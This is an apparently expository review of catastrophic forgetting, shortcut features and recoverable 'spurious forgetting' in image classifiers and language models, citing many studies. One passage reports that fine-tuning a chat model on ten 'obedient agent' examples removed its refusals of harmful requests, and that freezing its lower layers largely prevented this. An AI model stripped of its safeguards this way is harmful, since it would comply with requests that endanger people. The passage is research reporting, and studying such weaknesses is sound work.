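Lee and colleagues found a case in which replay does not correct local spurious features. A network had to tell young faces from old ones in two successive tasks. In the first task, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The second task reversed this, so gender did not predict age across the two tasks combined. The network learned the second task with replay, using the largest memory in the study.

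When the two tasks were otherwise alike, the biases cancelled out, and the accuracy gap between men and women was only about 3 points. In another version, everyone in the first task had a closed mouth and everyone in the second had a slightly open one. The gap was then 63 points on the first task and 44 on the second.

Lee and colleagues infer that the network used the mouth to tell which correlation applied. It could learn that women with closed mouths are young and women with open mouths are old. Real tasks usually differ in many ways, such as lighting or background, so a network may often be able to keep a separate shortcut for each task. Joint training on the same pictures could produce the same mouth-based rule, because the rule is accurate on nearly all of them.

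### Losses that appear only later

A shortcut that does little harm at first may still make a class easier to forget. In *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) trained networks on ten classes, one at a time. They added a tiny square to the corner of at least half the training pictures of one class, then tested the network on pictures without the square. For handwritten digits, the marked class was the digit 3, and 90% of its training pictures had a four-pixel square. Each pair of figures in the table shows accuracy on the marked class with and without squares in training.

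| Method and data | Right after learning the class | After all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal weights modification, digits | 92.9% / 99.5% | 51.9% / 89.3% |
| Replay, digits | 97.8% / 99.3% | 72.2% / 90.2% |
| Orthogonal weights modification, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% / 94.4% | 33.8% / 52.6% |
| Replay, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% / 95.4% | 46.8% / 54.8% |
| Separate module per task (CN-DPM), CIFAR-10 | 89.3% / 91.2% | 45.9% / 44.8% |

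The squares lowered the accuracy of orthogonal weights modification on digits by 7 points at first and by 37 points by the end. They had a negligible effect in joint training and did no lasting harm to CN-DPM, which gives each task its own part of the network.

The two-weight model shows how a delayed loss can arise. After the first task its weights are (0.4, 0.2), so a grey car, (0, 1), scores 0.2 and the model classifies it correctly. Suppose a later task changes the weights by (0.2, −0.4). Projection allows this change because it protects only cars whose colour supported the answer, and a blue car's score stays at 1. The grey car's score falls to −0.2, so the model now classifies it as a bike.

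In the earlier calculation, the second task contained yellow cars, which corrected the shortcut. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, no later task contained the digit 3, so the later data contained little that could correct the network's reliance on the square. Protection is less likely to preserve a shortcut when later data contradict it. Still, a method that keeps 52% accuracy on the old class is probably better than no protection, since a network trained plainly on one class at a time usually forgets the earlier classes entirely.

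### A shortcut in the second task

Earlier learning can also make a network less likely to pick up a new shortcut. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, propose the Einstellung Rigidity Index to measure whether old habits push a network towards shortcuts. (The Einstellung effect is the tendency of people to stick to a familiar method when a better one is available.) The index compares a network that has learned an earlier task with one trained from scratch on the new task alone. It has three parts:

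- **Adaptation delay** is how much longer the experienced network takes to reach a set accuracy.
- **Performance deficit** is how far its final accuracy falls below that of the new network.
- **Relative reliance** is how much more accuracy it loses when the shortcut is hidden.

Gu and Shi trained a ResNet-18 on eight broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes, then on four new groups. They put a magenta patch in the corner of every picture from two of the new groups. At test time, they measured accuracy on those two groups with the patch visible and with a black square over it.

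| Training | Patch visible | Patch hidden |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch on the new groups | 62.8% | 60.8% |
| Plain sequential | 60.0% | 69.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60.6% | 69.1% |
| Gradient projection memory | 60.2% | 69.4% |
| Replay with stored scores (DER++) | 60.1% | 67.6% |

The network trained from scratch lost 2 points when the patch was hidden, so it relied on the patch slightly. The networks already trained on the first task gained 7 to 10 points, which suggests that the patch interfered with their predictions. With plain sequential training, relative reliance was (60.0 − 69.5) − (62.8 − 60.8) = −11.5 points. Gu and Shi suggest that the networks had already learned more general features from the first task, much as pretraining helped with Lesort's squares.

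However, this result does not show that protection is safe. The first task had no patch, so the networks had no old shortcut to preserve. Plain sequential training gave nearly the same result as elastic weight consolidation and gradient projection memory, so the benefit probably came from the earlier training and not from protecting what the networks had learned. The patch was a weak shortcut, because it was the same for both marked groups and could not be used to tell them apart.

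### Methods designed to avoid shortcuts

The simplest remedy is to store old pictures where the shortcut fails. Lee and colleagues use group-class balanced greedy sampling to store equal numbers of pictures for each combination of class and spurious feature, such as grey cats and cats in colour, and retrain the last layer on them at the end. With 2,000 stored pictures, this raised the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation on the CIFAR-100 tasks from 41.1% to 49.8%, and the share of answers that became wrong after a colour switch fell from 46.2% to 31.9%. On faces, it reduced the gap between men and women from 28.4 points to 16.7, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.7%.

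This method has to know which feature is spurious. In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) try to do without that information. They point out that a memory filled at random mostly contains pictures that follow the shortcut. If 95% of the people wearing necklaces in the training pictures are women, a random sample of 100 such pictures will include only about five men. Replaying them repeats the bias of the original data.

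Their method, Learning without Shortcuts, uses the loss to find pictures that contradict a shortcut. A network usually learns the shortcut early, so these pictures tend to have a high loss after five passes through the data. The method divides the range of losses into equal intervals and reserves the same number of places in memory for each. It also groups similar pictures within each class and gives more weight in training to groups with high average error. The method improved both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group on three benchmarks of face photographs and tissue images. It sometimes beat methods that were given the spurious feature. A high loss can have other causes, such as a wrong label, so the method could also fill its memory with bad examples.

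Other methods suppress the suspected features directly. The method in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* (2023) drops some of the features that receive the most attention in the network and adjusts how many it drops as training continues. *BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) first encourages a network to learn shortcuts, then removes the units that contributed most to them. On three datasets of skin lesions and chest X-rays, it was more accurate and fairer than existing continual learning methods.

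Retraining only the last layer may fix only part of the problem. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some layers of a network on data with a shortcut and others on data without one. No single part of the network accounted for all the lost accuracy. The early layers mainly encoded the spurious feature, while the later ones mainly lost features that would have worked on clean data. The pattern varied so much between datasets and types of network that Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt a single layer-by-layer remedy would work for all.

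## Can a language model lose accuracy on facts it still stores?

A language model can stop answering a question correctly even though its weights still hold the fact. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, called this spurious forgetting. Despite the similar name, it differs from a loss caused by spurious features. A network that learned "red means car" never learned what a car looks like, so it has no better rule to recover. In spurious forgetting, the right kind of further training or questioning gets the model to answer correctly again, because it did learn the fact.

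In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut found that rehearsing some of a neural network's old associations can restore others. In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan reported that a different prompt can bring back abilities a language model seems to have lost. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must still have had those abilities.

### Recovering facts about invented people

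Zheng and colleagues began by examining why the chat model LLaMa-2-7B-Chat stops refusing harmful requests after a little further training. The model at first refused every harmful request in a standard test, but it refused none after training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient agent. Training on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. It seemed implausible that the first ten examples had erased what a very large safety dataset had taught. But refusing is a general behavior, and the ten refusals might have been enough to teach it again.

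Facts allow a cleaner test, because learning one person's birthday does not help with another's. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them. For the old task, they then trained it to answer questions about people from that group, using facts it already stored. For the new task, they trained it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data, so it also had to learn new facts.

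Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on the new task. To test whether the model still stored the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from different points in training. They trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which shared no facts with the first. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the new task scored 96%, compared with 11% without the extra training.

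The test is convincing evidence that most of the facts survived, but it doesn't show that a handful of examples would bring them back, because the retraining used half of the old questions. Zheng and colleagues' formal definition also requires the loss to return fully to its old value, so the 4% that wasn't recovered may be ordinary forgetting.

The collapse still came with a learning rate ten times smaller, though after about 1,000 steps instead of 200, so an unstable start to training does not explain it. The effect was slight when each new task covered 20 or 200 people and pronounced when it covered 2,000.

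### What "orthogonal" means here

Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. At the start of the new task, the gradients of the two tasks pointed in opposite directions. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier training on old questions, which suggests that these steps undid that training. Later steps changed the weights in a nearly perpendicular space, especially in the bottom layers (those closest to the input). Zheng and colleagues infer that the model then learned a new alignment that did not suit the old questions.

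Their theory uses a simplified network of linear layers. It assumes that each weight change ΔW satisfies

WᵀΔW = 0

where W is the layer's old weight matrix. The resulting change in output, ΔWx, is then at a right angle to every output that W could produce. Orthogonal projection protects old outputs by requiring ΔWx = 0 for old inputs x instead.

Suppose a layer turns an old input into the scores (1, 0) for two answers, and its second score is always zero. An update adds 2 to the second score for that input. The change, (0, 2), is at a right angle to (1, 0), so it satisfies the theory's condition. But the scores are now (1, 2), so the model picks the wrong answer. The first score is still 1, and subtracting 2 from the second would restore the right answer.

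The example shows how knowledge could survive a harmful update, but the theory adds little evidence that it does. Language models use residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. For such layers, Zheng and colleagues prove only that the output changes little along the main direction of the old features. They assume that the weight change is small, and a small change in any direction would give the same result. The recovery test is much stronger evidence that the knowledge survives.

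### Freezing the bottom layers

Zheng and colleagues tried freezing the bottom layers because the changes seemed to start there and build up. The table shows accuracy after the new task.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Seven bottom layers frozen, early stopping | 44.2% | 99.9% |
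| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing did much better than the other methods that store no old data, but accuracy was still far below the 96% that retraining could recover. The poor result for gradient projection is weak evidence about the usual protective method, because Zheng and colleagues projected out the average direction in which ten earlier runs had undone the old alignment, and those directions differed considerably from run to run.

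Freezing the model's six bottom layers also reduced the safety problem. After training on the ten identity examples, the model complied with 1.2% of harmful requests, compared with 99.8% without freezing. But freezing too much can prevent learning. In a test where a model had to learn a series of corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, while freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

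### Forgetting that reverses by itself

In the biography experiment, the model recalled old facts again only after training on old questions. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that training on new facts alone can first block recall of old ones and then restore it for many of them.

Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the list of cities, into two halves, using one for group A and the other for group B. They then trained the transformers on biographies of 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half, with no replay of the earlier biographies.

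In one transformer, accuracy on group A fell sharply to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93%, and then slowly declined to 75%. Accuracy on group B barely changed during the early drop. When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was no sharp early drop, and accuracy on the old facts declined slowly, reaching 94% after 1,000 steps.

A simpler transformer, without the usual feedforward layers, fell further, to 12%. Yet for 86% of A's facts, it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half. If the right answer was Boston, for example, the model typically ranked it below cities from B's half but above the other cities in A's half.

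### How new facts push old ones aside

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much smaller network that stores each fact as a link from a key to an answer. The key is a list of numbers that represents the question:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is common to all the facts, much as questions about hometowns have similar wording. The vector e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, then normalises h by rescaling it to a fixed length. A second matrix turns the result into a score for each answer.

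The collapse and recovery required all three of the model's main features. Forgetting was gradual when the keys had less in common or when the new answers came from the whole list. Without normalisation, accuracy on the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

The collapse follows from the way gradient descent changes W₁. Let δ be the gradient of a new fact's loss with respect to its hidden state. A step on that fact moves the hidden state of an old fact in the direction −δ, by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two keys. The parts specific to each fact are nearly at right angles, so this dot product is close to α for every pair. Averaged over all the new facts, the movement of every old hidden state is therefore about

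dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the new facts' gradients. At first, the network spreads its guesses for the new facts over both halves of the answer list, although the right answers all lie in one half. The gradients all push towards that half, while the differences between individual answers largely cancel out. The old facts move the same way, so their scores for B's answers rise.

The model also learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns the facts themselves. The common part of the gradient reaches every hidden state with weight α, while a fact's own gradient reaches its hidden state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the common part has 64 times the weight.

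### Why normalisation reverses the shift

Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the part of a hidden state that identifies the individual fact. In simplified form, Palit and colleagues find that

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_c − sγ_i) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. The two margins, γ_c and γ_i, measure how far the common and individual parts favour the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_c is larger than sγ_i and shrinks when it is smaller.

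At first γ_c is positive, because moving towards B's half helps with every new fact. It soon falls to about zero, because the common direction cannot distinguish the right answer from the others in that half. Meanwhile γ_i is negative, because the individual parts still strongly favour wrong answers, so the shift keeps growing. Once the network has learned the individual facts, γ_i becomes positive and the shift shrinks.

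Normalisation causes this reversal because it fixes the hidden state's total length, so when one part grows, the other shrinks. In the invented example below, an old fact's hidden state has a common part and an individual part, and normalisation rescales it to length 1. The right answer's score is 5 times the individual part, and the score for a wrong answer from B's half is 3 times the common part.

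| Stage | Hidden state | After normalisation | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on new facts | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Collapse | (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Recovery | (0.5, 1) | (0.45, 0.89) | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The individual part stays at 1 before normalisation, but normalisation shrinks it when the common part is large. This also happens to the new facts. Shrinking their individual parts helps while those parts point to wrong answers but hurts once they point to right ones, so training then reduces the shift. Without normalisation, a larger common part would not shrink the individual part, the equation would become ds/dt = αγ_c, and nothing would reduce the shift.

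Recovery is incomplete because the pull fades as the errors on the new facts disappear. Smaller changes specific to each old fact also accumulate, and nothing reverses them. When Palit and colleagues removed the common direction from every update during training, accuracy on the old facts no longer collapsed, but it still declined slowly, to 45% after 5,000 steps, compared with 51% without the removal.

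### Subtracting the shift

To test this explanation in the transformers, Palit and colleagues measured how the answer scores for A's facts had changed since training on new people began. They averaged the changes over all of A's facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and subtracted this average from each fact's scores. In the transformer with feedforward layers, subtracting it raised accuracy at the lowest point of the collapse from 53% to 99%. Only a slow decline remained, which they attribute to the changes specific to each fact.

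Applying only the average change lowered accuracy less than the real changes did. The average change brings the model close to getting old facts wrong, and the smaller changes specific to each fact then make many of its answers wrong. Subtracting the average helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical remedy, because calculating the average requires the old facts.

The timing also fits the equation. In the simpler transformer, the lowest point of the collapse came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was always between 36% and 44%. This accuracy depends on how much there is to learn, and was 89% with 125 new people instead of 500.

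### A pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model trained on ordinary text. They tracked its answers to 422 questions about the real world, such as where a company has its headquarters. They trained it in one experiment on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, and in another on real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token (a word or part of a word) as an old answer.

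Accuracy on the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%, because training on fact-filled documents made the model favour answers over other ways of continuing a sentence. Accuracy then collapsed, and although it recovered somewhat with invented people as the model learned the new facts, it kept falling with real products.

The equation suggests that training is less likely to reverse the shift for products because what they have in common remains useful for choosing among the new answers. The kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, whereas an invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so the model has to learn each person's employer separately.

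Palit and colleagues looked for hidden facts by splitting the change in each weight matrix into modes and removing the strongest one, which made up about 15% of a typical change by squared size. Kallel and colleagues split the weights themselves in the same way.

| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts, mode removed | New facts | New facts, mode removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
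| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

At step 400, removing the mode recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy with invented people and three quarters with real products. Removing a random mode of the same size made no difference. The products result is more striking because the model still stored most of the old facts, even though further training never restored its accuracy on them.

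The removal also erased part of what the model had just learned, so it may have merely returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models with equal accuracy on the new products. When both scored 66% on those products, the edited model got 79% of the old facts right, and the unedited one got 72%. The edit therefore did more than undo some of the training, although its advantage at that level of accuracy was modest.

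Palit and colleagues deliberately made their small network extreme, and they expect the recovery to be weaker on real data, though they think the collapse may be more general. They tested only one pretrained model, and the invented people and real products differ in more than how predictable their answers are.

### A mixture of the two explanations

Neither overwritten weights nor misleading features fully explains these results. The weights change, and reversing part of the change restores old answers, as the overwriting account predicts. But much of the old knowledge survives, and how far accuracy falls depends on what the new data have in common.

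The rule "the answer is in B's half" is true of every new fact but false for half of the old ones. Like Lesort's local spurious features, it holds only within one task. But the old scores could not change in Lesort's frozen-head experiment, whereas here learning the rule changes weights that the old facts also use. Learning the rule also favours the new answers as a group, as recency bias does in image classifiers.

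How long training continues also matters. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent forms. They then continued training on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms but could still use them as context, predicting the next symbol about as well as before when one appeared earlier in a sequence.

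The ability to read the missing forms broke down only after many times more training. Luo and colleagues attribute this to random noise that builds up in the weights. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps before a model stops producing the missing forms, but quadruples the number before it can no longer read them. They found a similar gap in a model trained on two languages and then on only one. Old knowledge that is hidden at first can therefore be lost later in the same training run.

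Some forgetting may also be unavoidable because a model has limited capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, but that this limit keeps it from falling below a certain level.

### Detecting spurious forgetting during training

If a program could tell hidden knowledge from lost knowledge, developers could use a quick repair for hidden knowledge and replay for lost knowledge. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes a detector that checks a model every 100 training steps. It combines how well the outputs match the correct answers, how similar the internal activations are to earlier ones, and the size of the gradient. Wang reports that it correctly identifies the type of forgetting in 86% to 91% of cases.

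The detector's accuracy is hard to interpret because Wang labelled the cases by how the models were trained. Wang labelled a case as spurious forgetting if the bottom 30% of the layers had been frozen, and as true forgetting if training had run for ten passes with little old data. Freezing keeps internal activations similar, so the detector may have learned only to recognise the training method. Freezing is also an odd way to produce examples of spurious forgetting, because Zheng and colleagues propose it as a remedy.

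Under Wang's definition, the detector could also classify recoverable facts as lost. The definition counts forgetting as true when the average internal activations for the old task move by more than a set amount. The common shift found by Palit and colleagues moves this average, yet much of the resulting loss is reversible.

Wang also reports that retraining only the output layer on 50 to 100 old examples repaired 94% to 96% of the cases flagged as spurious. But the tests used text classification, where that many examples might be enough to reteach a small set of classes. A stronger test would take its labels from a recovery experiment like Zheng and colleagues', where the retraining examples contain none of the tested facts.

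## How can one tell which cause lowered accuracy?

Several causes can lower accuracy at the same time, so telling them apart takes a series of tests. Suppose the vehicle network has become worse at recognising cars and bikes. Later training may have overwritten the features that separate them. The features may instead survive in a changed form that no longer matches the last layer (a misaligned last layer). The network may also confuse cars with buses, or it may rely on colour. The table shows the results expected if each cause acted alone.

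| Test | Overwritten features | Misaligned last layer | Confusion between tasks | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores on old pictures | Change | Change | Can stay the same | Can stay the same |
| Separate-head accuracy | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds on old pictures |
| Last layer retrained on old data | Stays low | Recovers | Recovers if the data cover all classes | Recovers if the data contradict the feature |
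| Lower layers restored | Recovers | Recovers | No change | No change |
| Brief retraining on a few old examples | Slow recovery | Fast recovery | Fast if new classes are included | Depends on the examples |
| Pictures where feature and label disagree | No special loss | No special loss | No special loss | Large loss, even right after the task |
| Joint training | Better | Better | Better | Better if other tasks contradict the feature |

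### Old outputs and the choice of head

The easiest test is to run the old pictures through the network again and compare the scores with those from the end of the old task. If the scores for the old classes are identical, as in Lesort's frozen-head experiment, overwriting cannot explain errors on those pictures. If the scores have changed, overwriting is possible but not certain. It helps to count the changed answers as well as measure how much the scores moved, because even a large shift may leave every answer the same, and a tiny one may change many answers if the top two classes were nearly tied.

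Next, one can score the same weights with separate heads and with a single head. If accuracy holds with separate heads but falls with a single head, the problem is in telling apart classes from different tasks. Part of the gap arises because a single head has more options, so the test needs a control such as Lesort's class means. The test can also miss changes to the weights, because recency bias may lower the scores for cars and bikes equally, which leaves the separate-head answers unchanged.

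### Can a new last layer recover the old accuracy?

If accuracy has fallen even with separate heads, a linear probe can help show whether the features survive. The probe is a new linear classifier trained on the network's fixed internal features with data from the old task. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Shuffling the order of the features before they enter the last layer would ruin accuracy, but a probe would recover all of it.

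*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) was an early study of this kind. It trained three types of network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate head for each set. The table shows accuracy on the first five classes.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
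| New linear classifier on internal features | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| The same on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The linear classifier recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in ResNet and VGG. However, it could use features from every part of the network, and after the second task it relied more on the earlier layers. The result therefore does not show that the features just below the last layer survived.

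Davari and colleagues probed each part of a ResNet separately on the same kind of split. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on the final block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Over ten CIFAR-100 tasks, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe still reached 64.8%.

Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, kept the original last layer and rotated, shifted and rescaled the changed features as a whole to match the old ones as closely as possible. This recovered about half as much accuracy as a new last layer did. Some of the misalignment therefore came from all the features moving together, which leaves their relative positions intact.

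### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe trains on labelled examples of the old task, so it may learn that task from scratch instead of measuring what the network retained. In Davari and colleagues' own results, a ResNet trained online (normally a single pass through the data) scored only 18.6% on its first task right after learning it. Nine tasks later it scored 12.2% on that task, but a probe reached 39.8%. The probe can't simply have uncovered an ability the network once had, because the network had never scored that high.

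Work on machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a network, shows even more clearly that a probe can identify a class the network was never trained on. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a network trained without any pictures of one class never gave that class as an answer, but a linear probe on its features still identified 45% of the pictures from that class.

A good control is therefore a network that never learned the old task. The untrained networks used by Ramasesh and colleagues are too weak a control, because later tasks also teach general features such as edges and shapes. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) used a better one in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They trained one network on 19 tasks of five ImageNet classes each, then trained another on the same sequence with one task left out.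 Right after the first network learned the omitted task, a probe on it scored 12 to 23 points higher than a probe on the second network, depending on the task. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was at most 2.3 points for each of the nine tasks they tested this way, so nearly everything the probe found at that point could have come from other tasks.

They also measured forgetting as a share of what the network gained from the task:

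relative forgetting = (accuracy right after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy right after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a network's accuracy rises from 20% to 85% during a task and later falls to 25%, while a probe's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% and later falls to 71%. The network loses 60 points and the probe only 14, but relative forgetting, the share of the gain that is later lost, is about 92% for the network and 93% for the probe. Hess and colleagues found this pattern in all but the first few tasks, and they conclude that features are forgotten about as catastrophically as outputs.

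Anthes and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their experiments, probe accuracy jumped when the network learned a task and stayed above its pre-task level during later tasks, which suggests that the network kept information specific to that task. But learning the later tasks could also have raised probe accuracy, so the comparison with a network that skipped the task is more convincing.

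Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, studied individual features using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. After further training, they fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones and checked which features reappeared. Many did, though recovery tended to weaken as the network learned more tasks. They counted a feature as lost only if the map failed to restore it and a classifier could not correctly detect it even once, so a feature that was "not lost" may still be useless in practice.

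### Restoring weights and retraining

Restoring old weights tests the effect of weight changes more directly. After training on the second task, Ramasesh and colleagues reset some layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers (apart from the head) raised first-task accuracy much more than resetting the lowest ones. Kallel and colleagues' reversal experiments do something similar with selected parts of each weight matrix.

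If restoring earlier weights recovers accuracy, the weight changes mattered, but they may have either destroyed the features or only misaligned them. A failure to recover proves little, because the old upper layers may not fit the changed layers below. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore also retrained the reset layers on the first task while keeping the lower layers as the second task had left them. Retraining only the last few stages recovered nearly all the original accuracy. Restoring weights also removes some of what the network learned later, so Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited language models with equal accuracy on the new facts.

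Brief retraining on old examples tests how easily an ability comes back. Ramasesh and colleagues retrained whole networks on the first task and saw accuracy recover quickly. ResNet even did better than a network trained for the same total number of passes on the first task alone. Training on the second task must have helped, so fast recovery is not purely a sign of memory. For facts, Zheng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others.

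### Checking for shortcuts

None of these tests reliably detects a misleading feature. Detecting one requires pictures in which the suspected feature no longer matches the label as it did in training, such as a yellow car if every training car was blue. The best time for a first test is right after the network learns the task, because later forgetting can't have caused a failure at that point. A low score can still mislead if editing the pictures damaged something else, and the test only detects features that someone thought to check. Lee and colleagues' work on opposite biases also shows that a network can use one shortcut in one task and another in the next, so the pictures should vary the other features that distinguish the tasks.

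Comparison with joint training shows how much accuracy sequential training loses in total, but not why, because joint training both prevents forgetting and lets the network compare every class with every other. Hess and colleagues therefore prefer to compare a sequentially trained network with copies of itself saved after each task, which together have forgotten nothing. On a task new to both, a probe on the copies' combined features scored almost 12 points higher than a probe on the sequentially trained network, so forgetting also makes a network less useful for new tasks.

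### How much replay is needed?

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls a fall in the network's own accuracy "shallow forgetting" and a fall in probe accuracy "deep forgetting". Storing a small share of the old data prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting required far more. The gap between the two closed only when the networks replayed nearly all the old data.

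The gap was largest with a single head. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-100, split into four tasks, with 5% of the old data stored. These results come from a deliberately difficult version in which all the features had to pass through a layer of only ten units.

| Setting | Network's own accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
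| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to how a network represents the few old pictures that are stored and used again in training. With long training, the features of stored pictures from one class bunch up around a single point, while those of the class's other pictures stay spread out. Suppose the stored pictures of class A all end up near (1, 0) and those of class B near (−1, 0). The last layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses A if the result is positive. With w₁ = 1, it classifies every stored picture correctly whether w₂ is 0 or 1. But another picture of class A might lie at (1, −2), where the result is 1 if w₂ is 0 and −1 if w₂ is 1, so only w₂ = 0 classifies it correctly. The features can still separate the classes, but the stored pictures don't determine which w₂ to use.

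If this is right, storing more pictures is an inefficient way to fix the last layer, and correcting for the bunching might allow much smaller memories. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose such a correction but have not yet built it. Because their probe trained on all the old data, it measures the accuracy the features could support, which a developer with a small memory might not be able to recover. In the class-incremental test, the probe also compared all the classes, so the gap there includes confusion between tasks as well as misalignment.

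Their results seem to conflict with those of Hess and colleagues, who stored 20 pictures per class and still found relative forgetting at least as bad in the features as in the outputs for nearly every task. The results differ partly because of how forgetting is measured, since a small fall in probe accuracy can be most of what the network gained from a task.

Davari and colleagues trained a network without replay, using a loss that pulls pictures of the same class together. They used old pictures only at the end, to classify by class means from five pictures per class. Average accuracy over ten CIFAR-100 tasks was 53.9%, compared with 54.8% for replaying five pictures per class throughout training and 35.5% for plain training. Replaying 20 per class reached 65.2%. A few old examples used only at the end can thus raise accuracy considerably, although the different loss may account for some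 of the gain.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Overwritten features | Misaligned last layer | Confusion between tasks | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on important weights | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect | May preserve |
| Orthogonal projection | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect | May preserve |
| Retraining the last layer on stored data | No effect | Corrects | Reduces | Depends on the data |
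| Replay with true labels | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Depends on the data |

Unlike penalties and projection, replay adds information about how old classes differ from new ones and whether an old rule was right. When a stored picture of a car appears in training alongside buses, the gradient raises the score for "car" and lowers the score for "bus", so the network learns to tell them apart. The gradient also helps the lower layers keep features that identify cars, and adjusts the last layer as those features change. If the stored car has an unusual colour, it also provides evidence against identifying cars by colour.

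When each task has its own head, a step that takes less computation can help. Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new head for up to five passes through the data before training the rest of the network. This reduced forgetting with little effect on performance on the new task. They suggest that some forgetting arises when the shared layers and a new, randomly initialized head adapt to each other.

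Hess and colleagues measured how much each method improved a network's features for an unseen task, compared with an untrained network. Replay with 20 pictures per class gained 24.7 points, about the same as plain training (24.9) and less than learning without forgetting (32.1). PackNet, which freezes old weights, gained only 19.5, probably because what it learns for one task is less useful for others.

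Language models can generate their own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of a model before training the original on something new, and had the copy generate text. They then penalised the model when its next-word probabilities on that text differed from the copy's. A small transformer learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Training without replay erased the earlier skills, but replaying generated examples preserved them completely.

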